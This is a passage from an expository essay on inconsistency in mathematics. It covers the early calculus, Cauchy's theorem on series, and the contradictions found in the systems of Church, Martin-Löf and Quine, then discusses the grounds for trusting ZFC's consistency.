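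The objection is right about justification, because chunk and permeate describes how someone can reach 2x without also reaching 1 = 2 but does not explain why 2x is the slope. The slope is 2x because the quotient equals 2x + o for every ordinary non-zero o, so it comes as close to 2x as one likes when o is small enough. This is the idea of a limit, which replaced infinitesimals in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Continuity and Infinitesimals* notes that infinitesimals later received rigorous foundations, beginning with Abraham Robinson's theory in the 1960s.

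### Whether the calculus was inconsistent

The philosopher Peter Vickers, in *Understanding Inconsistent Science* (2013), argues that most supposed examples of inconsistent science depend on reconstructions that depart too far from the history. According to Bangu's (2014) review of the book, Vickers separates the algorithm of the early calculus from its justification. An algorithm is a list of instructions, such as "divide by o, then delete any term containing o", and instructions are neither true nor false. In his view, they count as inconsistent only if they give wrong results, or different results for the same input, and the early calculus did neither.

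This is a little generous. The instructions applied to √(x²) at x = 0 give √(o²)/o, which is 1 if o is positive and −1 if o is negative, but the graph has no single slope there because it has a corner. Still, the functions people usually differentiated were smooth at almost every point.

The justification could still contain a contradiction, but Vickers finds that neither Newton nor Leibniz was committed to a contradiction. Newton knew a justification very close to the modern one, though he did not publish it for many years. Leibniz denied, especially in private letters, that infinitesimals exist, and seems to have treated them as useful fictions. Johann Bernoulli is the most likely to have held inconsistent beliefs about infinitesimals, but he was interested in solving problems and paid almost no attention to justification.

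Katz and Sherry (2012), in *Leibniz's Infinitesimals*, go further and argue that Leibniz's system contained no logical fallacy. They rely on his law of homogeneity, which relates infinitesimal quantities to ordinary ones. On this reading, step 3 replaces 2x + o with 2x, an ordinary quantity that differs from it only by an infinitesimal. The two are equal in a looser sense, and o never becomes zero. Robinson's theory contains a similar operation, although Robinson thought Berkeley had shown that the old reasoning was inconsistent. The dispute continues. In a talk in July 2026, Katz said that his group had published more than 80 articles on infinitesimals in about 16 years.

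On the other side, Nugraha, McKubre-Jordens and Diener (2020), in *Naïve Infinitesimal Analysis*, use the derivative of a quadratic as a standard example of inconsistency and note that physicists still calculate this way. Brown (2015), who co-authored the chunk-and-permeate model, calls Vickers's conclusion "rather deflating" in his review of Vickers's book.

Both sides can be right about different people. The three steps are inconsistent if "=" means strict equality throughout, and many users of the calculus never said whether it did. Vickers himself, in a 2014 article, calls the question of whether a theory is inconsistent a bad one, or at least unimportant. It matters only a little for the argument about foundations, because people either managed an inconsistency for generations or worked without exact rules, and neither supports the strict claim that mathematics needs formal foundations.

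### Cauchy's theorem on sums

Informality did cause mistakes once mathematicians began to prove general theorems about infinite series. In his 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*, Augustin-Louis Cauchy stated that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. A function is continuous if sufficiently small changes in x produce changes in its value that are as small as one likes.

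Cauchy's proof splits the sum s(x) into the sum of the first n terms, sₙ(x), and a remainder, rₙ(x). The first part is continuous because it is a finite sum of continuous functions. Since the series converges, the remainders at x and at a nearby point are both small when n is large. Cauchy concluded that s(x) can change only slightly between the two points.

In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem has exceptions, and gave this series:

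sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

For x between −π and π, the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as x rises towards π. At π, every term is 0, so the sum drops to 0.

The error in the proof is the claim about remainders. For every n, the sum sₙ of the first n terms is continuous and equals 0 at π. At points close enough to π, sₙ is therefore below 0.1 while the full sum s is above 1.5, so the remainder is greater than 1.4. The n needed to make the remainder small depends on the point, and no single n works for all points.

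The repair was to distinguish two kinds of convergence:

- A series converges at each point if, for every x and every error e > 0, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < e for all n ≥ N.
- It converges uniformly if, for every e > 0, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < e for all n ≥ N and every x.

N may depend on x in the first definition but not in the second. Cauchy's theorem is true for uniform convergence. George Stokes and Philipp Ludwig von Seidel independently found the problem in 1847, twenty-one years after Abel's counterexample, and Cauchy published a corrected version of the theorem in 1853.

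The same confusion can produce wrong numbers. As n increases through 1, 2, 3 and so on, the functions 2n²x·exp(−n²x²) tend to 0 at every fixed x from 0 to 1, so the area under their limit is 0. But the area under the nth function between 0 and 1 is 1 − exp(−n²), which tends to 1. Anyone who assumes that the limit of the areas equals the area under the limit will calculate it as 0 instead of 1.

Euler had used Abel's series in the eighteenth century, so someone in 1821 who knew the series and accepted Cauchy's theorem had a hidden inconsistency in their beliefs. Some historians, following Robinson, defend Cauchy by reading his condition as also requiring convergence at points infinitesimally close to ordinary ones, which would make the theorem true. Cauchy's informal wording allows both readings, so readers could not tell from it exactly what he had claimed.

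Stokes and Seidel needed only a more exact definition of one concept to correct the theorem. They had no formal system and did not need axioms for the whole of mathematics. Infinitesimals did not cause the error, because the ambiguity about N remains if one uses only ordinary numbers. The episode is evidence that exactness protects against error, but it gives little support to the demand for a single foundation.

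### Turing's falling bridge

Ludwig Wittgenstein lectured on the foundations of mathematics at Cambridge in 1939, and Alan Turing attended. The published text, *Wittgenstein’s Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*, is based on notes by four other listeners. Wittgenstein thought that logicians worried too much about contradictions. He responded to the liar paradox ("I am lying") with "Well, so what?" and thought that people could simply refuse to draw further conclusions.

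Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, identifies two objections from Turing. One was that people who give up the rule of explosion can still derive whatever they like by other routes, as the algebraic derivation of 1 = 2 illustrates. Turing said that someone who multiplied in Frege's symbolism could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong result. According to the blog post *Wittgenstein Vs Turing* (2013), Wittgenstein replied to a similar point that we would not call such a procedure multiplication.

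Turing's other objection was practical. Suppose that clerks use a system of calculation to build a bridge, the bridge falls down, and someone then finds a contradiction in the system. Wittgenstein replied that a bridge can fall because the engineers had a wrong natural law or because somebody made a mistake in calculation. It seemed to him that Turing wanted a third reason, that the calculus itself was wrong. The philosopher Charles Chihara later sided with Turing, insisting that the engineers might recheck their data and their physics, find everything in order, and still have used rules that lead from truths to falsehoods.

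Matthíasson defends Wittgenstein with two cases in which engineers have a rule against drawing conclusions from contradictions. In the first, they derive 12 × 12 = 144 on one page and its negation on another, and use both without noticing. They have broken their rule, which is a mistake in calculation that a sufficiently rigorous check would find. In the second, they derive that force does not equal mass times acceleration, and build on that. The bridge then breaks because their description of the world is false, and it would do the same damage if the system were consistent.

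He is right that the false sentence does the damage, but this only partly answers Turing. A check for broken rules works only if somebody can recognize the contradiction, and the two conflicting results may be hundreds of pages apart and look nothing alike. If the engineers started from correct physics and followed every rule, a false conclusion about force came from their mathematics, and blaming a wrong natural law would send them to look for the error in the physics. Inconsistency is also worse than an ordinary error in that an inconsistent classical system can prove any falsehood, whereas a consistent system with one false axiom proves only some.

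Turing and Wittgenstein still disagreed about how likely a disaster was. Turing thought it almost certain that a contradiction would make something go wrong somewhere, and Wittgenstein replied that nothing ever had gone wrong that way. Neither had evidence about how often contradictions cause such failures. The logician Torkel Franzén (2003), writing to a mailing list on foundations, called it a reasonable question whether a hidden contradiction can bring down a bridge.

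### When an inconsistent framework is safe

The early calculus was fairly safe because people knew where its assumptions conflicted. After Berkeley, any mathematician could point to the step at which o changed from non-zero to zero, and could avoid dividing by o afterwards. Frege could not take this kind of precaution with Basic Law V because he did not know that it led to a contradiction. His use of it did little harm mainly because he needed only a small, consistent part of what it implied to get the results he wanted.

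Independent checks also helped. Euler could compare his formula with a sum he had worked out by hand, and astronomers could wait to see whether the comet appeared when predicted. Such checks can catch a wrong answer without showing whether it came from a contradiction, a false law or a slip in arithmetic. They work less well for general theorems. Cauchy's false theorem said that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. Someone could have tested it on many power series, such as 1 + x + x² + …, and found no exception, because power series have continuous sums inside their intervals of convergence. It is also dangerous to first test a calculation by building a bridge that relies on it.

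Longer calculations are also riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of combining two incompatible assumptions. A ten-step calculation then goes wrong about once in a thousand times, and a 10,000-step calculation about 63% of the time. The risk therefore matters for Turing's clerks, even though a person solving a textbook problem can ignore it.

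Combining frameworks is riskier than using each separately. Nugraha and colleagues give an example with infinite whole numbers, which arise in theories of infinitesimals because the reciprocal of an infinitesimal is infinite. In ordinary arithmetic, every non-empty collection of whole numbers has a least member. But the infinite whole numbers have no least member, since if s is infinite, s − 1 is infinite too. Merging the two theories without restricting this rule therefore leads to a contradiction, even though each theory can be consistent separately. Nugraha and colleagues again respond by dividing the merged system into chunks.

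People learned the order of steps in the calculus from teachers and worked examples, and most never had to state it. Clerks who follow written rules, or a program that derives consequences in any order the rules permit, would need explicit rules for which assumptions they may use together. Writing those rules exactly for the whole of the calculus would be a large part of the work of formalizing it.

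## Formal systems that turned out to be inconsistent

Exact rules can contradict one another, as Frege's did. Later logicians designed their systems to avoid Russell's paradox, but several were inconsistent anyway. Experts wrote all of these systems, and one author had a proof that his was consistent.

### Church's logic and Curry's paradox

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, published a new foundation for logic in 1932 and revised it in 1933. He wanted to do without Russell's hierarchy of types, so he took functions as basic and let any function apply to anything, including itself. His notation λx.M names the function that takes x to M. For example, λx.x² is the squaring function, so (λx.x²)(3) equals 9. In his system, a predicate is a function whose values are propositions.

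This language can express Russell's paradox. Let R be λx.not-(xx), the predicate that holds of x if x does not hold of itself. Then RR equals not-RR. In *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic*, Church therefore restricted the law of excluded middle, which says that either a proposition or its negation is true. He hoped that a predicate could be undefined for some arguments, so that RR would be neither true nor false and no contradiction would follow.

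In 1934 Church's students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser found a contradiction by a different argument, which they published in 1935. As Cantini and Bruni explain, Church's system can list all the functions on whole numbers that it can prove have a value for every number. Call them f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. The system can prove that g has a value for every n, so g is on the list, say as fₖ. But then g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1. The argument adapts Richard's paradox about definable real numbers. Church had prompted it by using the same paradox to prove a limit on what his system could establish. The argument also showed that a related system by Haskell Curry was inconsistent.

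Kleene and Rosser needed a long proof, because they had to reconstruct a good deal of arithmetic inside the system. In 1942 Curry published a much shorter argument. Let B be any sentence, and define

H = λY.(YY implies B) and A = HH.

Applying H to itself replaces Y with H, so HH equals "HH implies B". In other words, A equals "A implies B". Five lines then prove B:

1. A implies A (every sentence implies itself).
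2. A implies (A implies B) (line 1, with the second A replaced by its equal).
3. A implies B (line 2, since assuming A twice is no different from assuming it once).
4. A (line 3, since "A implies B" equals A).
5. B (lines 3 and 4).

The derivation needs only self-application and a conditional that obeys the usual rules. It does not use "not", so restricting excluded middle cannot block it. Łukasiewicz's conditional violates the rule used in line 3, so his logic blocks the derivation there, much as it blocks Russell's paradox.

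Church's conditional was more restricted than this one, so the five-line proof may not apply to his system unchanged. But Curry identified a conflict that affects both Church's system and his own. A system is inconsistent if it has a name for every function describable in it and also lets one assert "A implies B" whenever B follows from A. Each feature seems harmless, and logicians worked on such systems for about ten years before anyone wrote down the short proof.

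Church dropped the logic and kept the functions and the rules for calculating with them, which became the lambda calculus. It still allows self-application, but without rules for asserting propositions, a term like HH is only a calculation. For example, (λx.xx)(λx.xx) turns into itself at every step and never finishes. Church and Rosser proved in 1936 that if an expression simplifies in two different ways, both results can be simplified to a common one, so no calculation can end in two different answers.

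In *An unsolvable problem of elementary number theory*, Church traced the idea of a λ-definable function to his 1933 paper and to Kleene's later work. He proposed an exact definition of what people can calculate by following a rule, and the functions that meet it are the same as the λ-definable ones. The most valuable part of his foundation for logic was the lambda calculus, which became one of the standard models of computation.

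### Martin-Löf's type of all types

*A Theory of Types* (1971), by the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, presents a foundation in which every mathematical object has a type. It treats a proposition as the type of its proofs. For example, Cole's two factors, together with the multiplication, would be an object of the type "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime". A proposition is true if there is an object of that type. The absurd proposition, ⊥, states that every proposition is true. An object of type ⊥ would be a function that takes any type and produces an object of it, so it would prove every proposition. The theory is consistent if nobody can construct such a function.

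Martin-Löf's theory has one axiom, V ∈ V, where V is the type of all types. The rest consists of rules for building types and objects. The argument for the axiom is that types are mathematical objects, so they need a type, V, and since V is itself a type, it belongs to V. Martin-Löf also expected the axiom to make category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures, easy to formalize, because category theorists want to speak of the category of all categories. Russell's paradox did not seem to threaten the theory, because "a ∈ A" is something one derives in it, not a proposition one can negate, so one cannot define the type of all types that do not belong to themselves.

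In 1972 the French logician Jean-Yves Girard showed that the theory is inconsistent. Thierry Coquand recounts in *Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory* that Girard found the contradiction while studying an extension of a calculus of his own, and that it carries over to Martin-Löf's theory. Palmgren describes it as a variant of Burali-Forti's paradox. A well-ordering is an ordering without endless descending sequences, such as the usual order of the whole numbers. The idea of the derivation is as follows:

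1. Let S be the type of all well-orderings, on any type whatever.
2. Order the members of S by length, so that a shorter well-ordering comes before a longer one.
3. This ordering of S is itself a well-ordering, so it is a member of S. Call it Ω.
4. Every well-ordering W is as long as the part of S that comes before W. So every W is shorter than Ω, which orders the whole of S.
5. Since Ω is a member of S, Ω is shorter than itself. Then Ω, Ω, Ω, … is an endless descending sequence, which step 3 excludes.

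The axiom V ∈ V makes S an ordinary type. If types came in levels, S would be one level above the types whose well-orderings it contains, and Ω would not be a member of S.

As with Church's logic, shorter proofs of inconsistency came later. Coquand gives a version of a paradox by A. Hurkens that consists of twelve short definitions, the last of which is an object of type ⊥. Coquand also found a contradiction in a weaker system that Girard had called "maybe consistent".

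Martin-Löf had a proof that his theory was consistent. He argued that every expression in the theory simplifies, in finitely many steps, to one that cannot be simplified further. This would imply consistency, because no fully simplified object of type ⊥ exists. Such an object would have to take an arbitrary type X and produce an object of type X using only X, but X is an object of type V, not of type X.

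Logicians have often reported that this proof assumed the principle in dispute, and Martin-Löf's text confirms this. He assigns each type a triple consisting of a type T, an object of T and a condition on expressions. The first member of the triple for V is the type of all such triples. To justify the axiom V ∈ V, he has to show that V's own triple belongs to that type, which he calls immediately clear. It is clear only if the collection of triples, which draws on all types, is itself a type. His reasoning about the theory therefore uses the same self-reference as V ∈ V. Coquand likewise explains that the proof was formally correct but that its language had a type of all types.

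Martin-Löf came close to noticing the problem. He wrote that the abstract notions in the proof were "essentially of the kind that are formalized in the theory itself", but he took this as support for Gödel's view that such proofs need abstract notions, not as a warning. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a proof with the same assumptions gave no reason to trust the theory. Coquand points out that a consistency proof is conclusive only if the theory used to carry it out is consistent, whereas a contradiction is a definite object that anyone can inspect.

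The failure also affected proof checking. Martin-Löf had concluded that a machine could always decide whether a given expression proves a given proposition. Reinhold (1989) argued from Girard's paradox that no algorithm can do this for a language with a type of all types. To compare two types, a checker has to simplify them, and some expressions can be simplified forever. A person could still verify a derivation that wrote out every simplification step, but the expression alone would no longer be enough.

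Martin-Löf gave up V ∈ V but kept the idea of propositions as types. According to *Martin-Löf's Type Theory*, his later versions are all predicative, which means roughly that no definition may generalize about a totality containing the thing it defines. This makes them weaker, and they can no longer express all of second-order logic. Setzer's *Well-ordering proofs for Martin-Löf Type Theory* determines the exact strength of one of them, partly by translating it into a set theory. The translation would turn any contradiction in the type theory into one in the set theory, so the type theory is consistent if the set theory, which logicians understand better, is consistent.

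Coquand and Gérard Huet kept more of the original strength in their Calculus of Constructions. It has a type of propositions, Prop, which belongs to a further type, but no type belongs to itself. A proposition may be defined by reference to all propositions. Coquand advises against also allowing such definitions at a second level, and would instead add a series of predicative types above Prop, each belonging to the next. Lean uses a descendant of this calculus.

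### Quine's classes and Reinhardt's axiom

In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called New Foundations. It lets a condition define a set only if the condition is stratified, meaning that one can number its variables so that in every "x ∈ y" the number of y is one higher than that of x. "x is not in x" fails this test because x would need two numbers. But the restriction also weakens proof by induction, which applies only to properties that define sets. The property n < 2ⁿ, for example, does not look stratified.

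Quine tried to fix this in *Mathematical Logic* (1940) by adding classes, which are collections that need not be members of anything. He let any stratified condition define a set, even one that quantified over all classes. One could then define the whole numbers as the objects that belong to every class containing 0 and the successor of each of its members. These numbers form a set, and induction on them works for every property. In *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox*, Forster (2026) thinks this probably attracted Quine to the rule.

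Unfortunately, the rule does the same for the ordinals. New Foundations already has a set of all ordinals and avoids Burali-Forti's paradox only because it cannot prove, by induction, that the ordinals below α form a sequence of length α. With full induction this becomes provable, and the paradox returns. Hao Wang found a small repair, which was to bar the conditions that define sets from quantifying over classes. Quine adopted it in the revised edition of *Mathematical Logic* (Quine 1951), whose preface is dated almost eleven years after that of the first edition. The publisher announced that the revision eliminated "minor inconsistencies", which understated the problem.

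In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed adding a new axiom to set theory, one of a family of axioms about extremely large infinite sets. Many of these axioms posit a map from the universe of sets into part of that universe that moves at least one set but preserves every truth about sets. The axioms grow stronger as the part comes to resemble the whole, and Reinhardt's axiom posits a map from the universe to itself. Kenneth Kunen proved in 1971 that this axiom is inconsistent with ZFC. His proof uses the axiom of choice, so set theorists still study Reinhardt's axiom in theories without choice. They also kept slightly weaker axioms that the proof does not refute.

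### How long the contradictions took to find

| System | Date | What seemed right about it | Who found the contradiction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church's logic | 1932–33 | Without full excluded middle, Russell's sentence could be neither true nor false | Kleene and Rosser | About 2 years |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Stratification had blocked the known paradoxes, and classes gave full induction | Rosser, and independently Roger Lyndon | About 18 months |
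| Reinhardt's axiom | Late 1960s | It was the natural limit of a series of accepted axioms | Kunen, assuming choice | A few years |
| Martin-Löf's type theory | 1971 | Types are objects, so they need a type, and a proof seemed to show consistency | Girard | About a year |

In each case somebody other than the author found the contradiction, and exact rules made this easier. In *The Burali-Forti paradox*, Rosser (1942) had to assume only that his readers knew Quine's book. He had written to Quine in September, apparently of 1941, that he could not convince himself the system was free of the paradox. Quine was busy and asked him to look into it. By late October Rosser had a proof that Quine accepted. Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, came upon the same contradiction that month and assumed he had made a mistake. He could not find one, and sent Quine the proof in December.

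The contradictions also helped people decide what to remove, though some narrowed the choice more than others. Wang could identify one permission in one rule as the problem, and Martin-Löf had only one axiom to give up. Curry's derivation left several choices, and logicians have tried dropping the logic, weakening the conditional and bringing back types.

The table doesn't show how often formal systems are inconsistent, because it includes only systems that someone has proved inconsistent. It would look the same if these four were the only inconsistent systems among a hundred, or if another forty contained contradictions that nobody had found. The times taken to find the contradictions are misleading for the same reason. If the contradiction in Martin-Löf's theory had taken 200 years to find, it would not be in the table yet, so the times are short partly because the table leaves out contradictions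 that are hard to find.

The time it took to find each contradiction also depended on who was looking. Rosser helped refute two of the four systems, whereas Frege's repaired law had few readers and went unrefuted for decades. Everyone in the table except Kunen adapted paradoxes that were already famous. A system that has survived scrutiny by such readers is therefore unlikely to contain a close variant of a known paradox, but its survival is weaker evidence against a new kind of contradiction.

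Records of failed searches for contradictions would help fill the gap. Rosser published one for New Foundations in 1939. Its abstract, reproduced on ScienceGate, describes the methods he tried and why each failed. Forster reports that Randall Holmes has since proved New Foundations consistent, and with it the system in the revised version of Quine's book. Estimating a rate of failure would require many records like Rosser's, but logicians who look for a contradiction and don't find one seldom have anything to publish.

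## Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and the grounds for trusting it

Ernst Zermelo published his axioms for set theory in 1908, six years after Russell wrote to Frege. The systems of Church, Quine and Martin-Löf each failed within about two years, but nobody has found a contradiction in Zermelo's axioms, or in ZFC, the stronger system that later logicians built from them. Zermelo wanted axioms narrow enough to exclude the known contradictions but wide enough "to retain all that is valuable in this theory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory*). He also hoped to prove them consistent, but failed. According to Maddy's *Set-theoretic foundations* (2017), Hilbert encouraged him to publish anyway, partly because Zermelo needed publications for his career.

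### How separation blocks Russell's paradox

Zermelo replaced naive comprehension with the axiom of separation: for any set A and any exact condition, there is a set containing exactly those members of A that meet the condition. Russell's derivation now runs as follows:

1. Let A be any set, and let r be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves (separation).
2. For every x, x is in r if and only if x is in A and x is not in x.
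3. r is in r if and only if r is in A and r is not in r (line 2, with r for x).
4. If r is in r, then by line 3 it is not. So r is not in r.
5. If r were in A, line 3 would put r in r, which contradicts line 4. So r is not in A.

In Frege's system, "r is not in r" was enough to put r in r. Under separation, r is in r only if it is also in A, so the last line shows only that r is not in A. The argument that gave Frege a contradiction now proves that every set A leaves something out, and therefore that there is no set of all sets. For example, let A be the set whose only members are the empty set ∅ and the set {∅}. Neither is a member of itself, so r contains both and is identical to A. Since A is not one of its own members, r is not in A.

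Separation only picks out parts of sets that one already has. Other axioms supply new sets, such as the power set of a given set (the set of all its subsets), the union of a collection of sets, and at least one infinite set. ZFC adds two axioms to Zermelo's. Replacement says that if a rule assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. Foundation excludes sets that contain themselves and endless descending chains of membership. Zermelo had also left vague which conditions separation allows. His successors required a condition to be a formula written with "is a member of", "equals" and the vocabulary of logic. This excludes "definable in finitely many words", the phrase behind the paradoxes of König and Richard.

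### Sets built in stages

The usual picture behind these axioms is that sets come in stages. Each stage contains every set whose members all come from earlier stages. The first stage has only the empty set, and the next four have 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 sets. Infinite sets first appear in the stage after all the finite ones, because its sets can have members from any of those stages. The stages continue without end.

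There is no last stage of set formation. *What Do We Want a Foundation to Do?* (Maddy, 2019) explains that there is therefore no stage at which all the sets are available to be members of one set. No set contains itself, because its members come from earlier stages. Every set therefore meets Russell's condition "x is not in x", so a set of everything that meets it would be the set of all sets, which is never formed.

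If this picture describes something, then the axioms are true of it and cannot lead to a contradiction. Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, doubt that the picture is clear enough to justify the axioms. The stages cannot follow one another in time, since nobody could finish infinitely many of them. Their order also cannot mean that earlier sets could exist without later ones, because on the usual view a set could not exist without its power set. If "stage" is just a label for a set's position in an ordering, the picture comes close to repeating the axioms and gives less independent support for them.

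There are other pictures of sets. Some computer scientists and linguists use sets that contain themselves, which foundation forbids, and Quine's New Foundations has a set of all sets. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that even if "set" means something built in stages, one can ask whether there are also "shmets", which are like sets except that foundation need not hold for them. The dispute would then resemble one about whether "line" means a Euclidean or a hyperbolic line, and an omniscient reasoner would also have to choose between the meanings.

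### What ZFC is for

Maddy thinks arguing over what deserves the name "foundation" is unproductive, and instead lists the jobs that mathematicians want a foundation to do. The table combines the lists from her two papers and adds a judgement about a reasoner that is certain of everything its axioms prove.

| Job | What it involves | Use to a deductively omniscient reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Comparing how likely theories are to be inconsistent | It knows all the comparisons that its axioms prove, but may still doubt that ZFC is consistent |
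| Generous arena | Treating the objects of every branch within one theory | Some, since it must specify which objects it is combining |
| Shared standard | Agreeing on what counts as a construction or proof | It needs axioms in common with others, but not proofs |
| Metamathematical corral | Describing all of mathematics as one system, to prove what that system cannot do | It needs the axioms to ask the question, but not a proof to answer it |
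| Elucidation | Replacing a vague concept with an exact one | As much as anyone |
| Essential guidance | Showing which structures and methods are worth pursuing | Perhaps some, since knowing every theorem does not show which ones matter |
| Proof checking | Verifying actual proofs mechanically | None |

Elucidation is the clearest example of a purpose of formal foundations that has nothing to do with limited reasoning. When Richard Dedekind taught calculus in the nineteenth century, he found that its basic theorems rested on a picture of an unbroken line. He replaced the picture with an exact condition on sets of rational numbers. His definition could not have been deduced from the vague idea, so even a logically omniscient reasoner would have needed one.

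The generous arena and the shared standard serve both purposes. Maddy quotes the philosopher John Burgess, who also thinks that a separate system for each branch is not enough, because mathematicians use results from one branch in another and need compatible starting points. An omniscient reasoner could detect conflicts without a common system, but it would still have to say whether the "numbers" of one branch were the same objects as those of another.

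According to Maddy, essential guidance comes mainly from category theory, and only for the more algebraic parts of mathematics. She credits the demand for practical proof checking to univalent foundations, a recent development of Martin-Löf's type theory, and doubts that set theory will help meet it. Chow (2018), in *Maddy paper on what Foundations accomplish*, points out that Mizar, an established proof assistant, uses set theory. He also notes that two of the jobs conflict, because a generous arena should have as many sets as possible, while the safest theory assumes as little as possible.

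Maddy rejects two other roles that people have given set theory. The first is to reveal what mathematical objects really are. Zermelo represented the number 2 as {{∅}} and John von Neumann as {∅, {∅}}, and neither can claim to have found the true number 2. The second is to be the source of mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians knew many theorems before anyone wrote down the axioms, and they are more certain of some facts of arithmetic than of ZFC. Bounded reasoners could therefore know some mathematics without ZFC, even if they need it for other reasons.

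### Gödel's second theorem

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Let Con be the arithmetical sentence that expresses this consistency. Gödel's coding also provides a sentence G that is equivalent to "ZFC does not prove G". The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that ZFC proves G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so ZFC also proves "ZFC proves G", which is equivalent to not-G. ZFC is therefore inconsistent.
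2. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove G.
3. Line 2 is a fact about finite proofs, and ZFC is strong enough to prove it. ZFC therefore proves "Con implies G".
4. If ZFC proved Con, it would also prove G, and by line 1 it would be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* explains where the obvious argument for consistency fails. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves that there is a set in which all the axioms of PA are true, and that the rules of logic never lead from sentences true in such a set to a false one. ZF therefore proves that PA is consistent. To prove its own consistency this way, ZF would have to prove that some set makes all the axioms of ZF true, which it cannot do. It can prove this for some weaker set theories. The article *Zermelo set theory* notes that Zermelo's original axioms are true in certain levels of the staged universe, so ZFC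 proves them consistent.

Adding an axiom that some level is large enough to satisfy all of ZFC gives a stronger theory that proves ZFC consistent. But anyone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory.

### Relative consistency

Mathematicians can still prove that if one theory is consistent, so is another. The idea is older than set theory. In the nineteenth century, geometers began to use "points at infinity", where parallel lines meet, and worried that these invisible points might lead to contradictions. Karl von Staudt identified each such point with the collection of all lines parallel to a given line. Statements about points at infinity then become statements about ordinary lines, so a contradiction in the new geometry would yield one in the old.

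Gödel used a similar method for the axiom of choice, under which every collection of non-empty sets has a function that selects one member from each. Mathematicians disputed this axiom more than any other. In the late 1930s Gödel described a smaller universe, usually called L, in which each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from earlier ones. He showed that if ZF is consistent, the axioms of ZFC are true in L, and so is the continuum hypothesis. The axiom of choice may still be false, but adding it to ZF cannot create a contradiction if ZF has none.

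Relative consistency proofs let mathematicians use ZFC to judge the risk that another theory is inconsistent. Even Vladimir Voevodsky, who started univalent foundations, expected set theory to remain "the most important benchmark of consistency", as Maddy reports. He wanted each addition to his own languages to come with a proof that it was at least as consistent as ZFC. Given such a proof, any contradiction in the new theory would yield one in ZFC, so everyone who works with the theory is indirectly testing ZFC. But these proofs do not show that ZFC itself is consistent.

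### A century without a contradiction

People often say that if ZFC were inconsistent, somebody would have found a contradiction by now. Corfield mentions this argument in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* when he discusses how people's failure to discover something can be evidence. He compares such evidence to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

A deductively omniscient reasoner may be unsure that ZFC is consistent, but it already knows what any finite search for a contradiction would find. Learning that mathematicians have searched for a century without success therefore gives it no new evidence, and its credence in consistency stays the same.

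Corfield concludes that a Bayesian account of mathematical reasoning has to give up logical omniscience. He uses Fermat's last theorem to illustrate the problem. If the theorem were false, some numbers would form a counterexample, which a calculation in ZFC could verify. If ZFC also proved the theorem, it would be inconsistent. So, assuming that Andrew Wiles's proof can be carried out in ZFC, an omniscient reasoner must be at least as confident of the theorem as it is of the consistency of ZFC, and must have been so before Wiles was born.

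The record can be evidence for a bounded reasoner, but counting theorems is a poor way to measure it. Corfield discusses Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to drawing balls from a bag of unknown contents. If the first m balls drawn are all white, the probability that the next n will all be white is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). If each white ball is a proof that leads to no contradiction, then after a million such proofs there is about a 50% chance that the next million will all be free of contradictions. The probability falls towards 0 as n grows, so by this rule no finite record could support the claim that a contradiction will never appear.

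Corfield cites Roger Rosenkrantz, who agrees that instances alone cannot raise the probability of such a claim above zero but thinks that other arguments can. For ZFC, the staged picture can serve as such an argument, because it gives the bounded reasoner some reason to expect consistency before they count any theorems. The lack of contradictions can then increase their confidence.

How much the record should increase our confidence depends on whether it would look different if ZFC were inconsistent. Corfield gives two relevant examples. Mathematicians have checked 1.5 billion cases of the Riemann hypothesis, and he thinks another 100 million of the same kind would hardly matter, while 100 million from a far more remote range would count for a little more. By contrast, a few sums convinced people that two distant areas of mathematics were connected. The coefficients 196,884 and 21,493,760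 of a function from the theory of elliptic curves equal 196,883 + 1 and 21,296,876 + 196,883 + 1. All the numbers in these sums are dimensions associated with a huge symmetry group called the monster. Further matches of this sort would have been very unlikely by chance.

Most published theorems, like additional nearby cases of the Riemann hypothesis, are a weak test of whether Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is consistent. They use fairly small infinite sets and would probably survive even if the more powerful uses of replacement led to a contradiction. Research on very large infinite sets is a better test because it uses stronger assumptions, and Kunen's refutation of Reinhardt's axiom shows that researchers in this area can find contradictions. But neither provides much evidence against a contradiction whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write.

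The resulting confidence is hard to quantify. Nelson's *Warning Signs of a Possible Collapse of Contemporary Mathematics* reports an informal poll in which students of foundations generally gave odds of 100 to 1 that ZFC is consistent. That is a credence of about 0.99, which Nelson considered far below the certainty that people usually attribute to mathematics. But nobody could collect on a bet that ZFC is consistent, because a contradiction might always turn up later. MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) restricts its theory of fair bets to questions that an algorithm can decide, since a bet on a statement with neither a proof nor a refutation has no defined outcome. A bet that nobody will publish a contradiction by 2100 can be settled, but its odds also depend on how hard contradictions are to find.

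MacFie also quotes Gödel's view that the probability of some general statements about numbers approaches 1 as one verifies more cases. George Boolos asked how many cases it would take for the probability to pass 0.999. Nobody has a rule for calculating this number for ZFC, so calling ZFC "very likely consistent" is a judgement.

### Intuition as evidence

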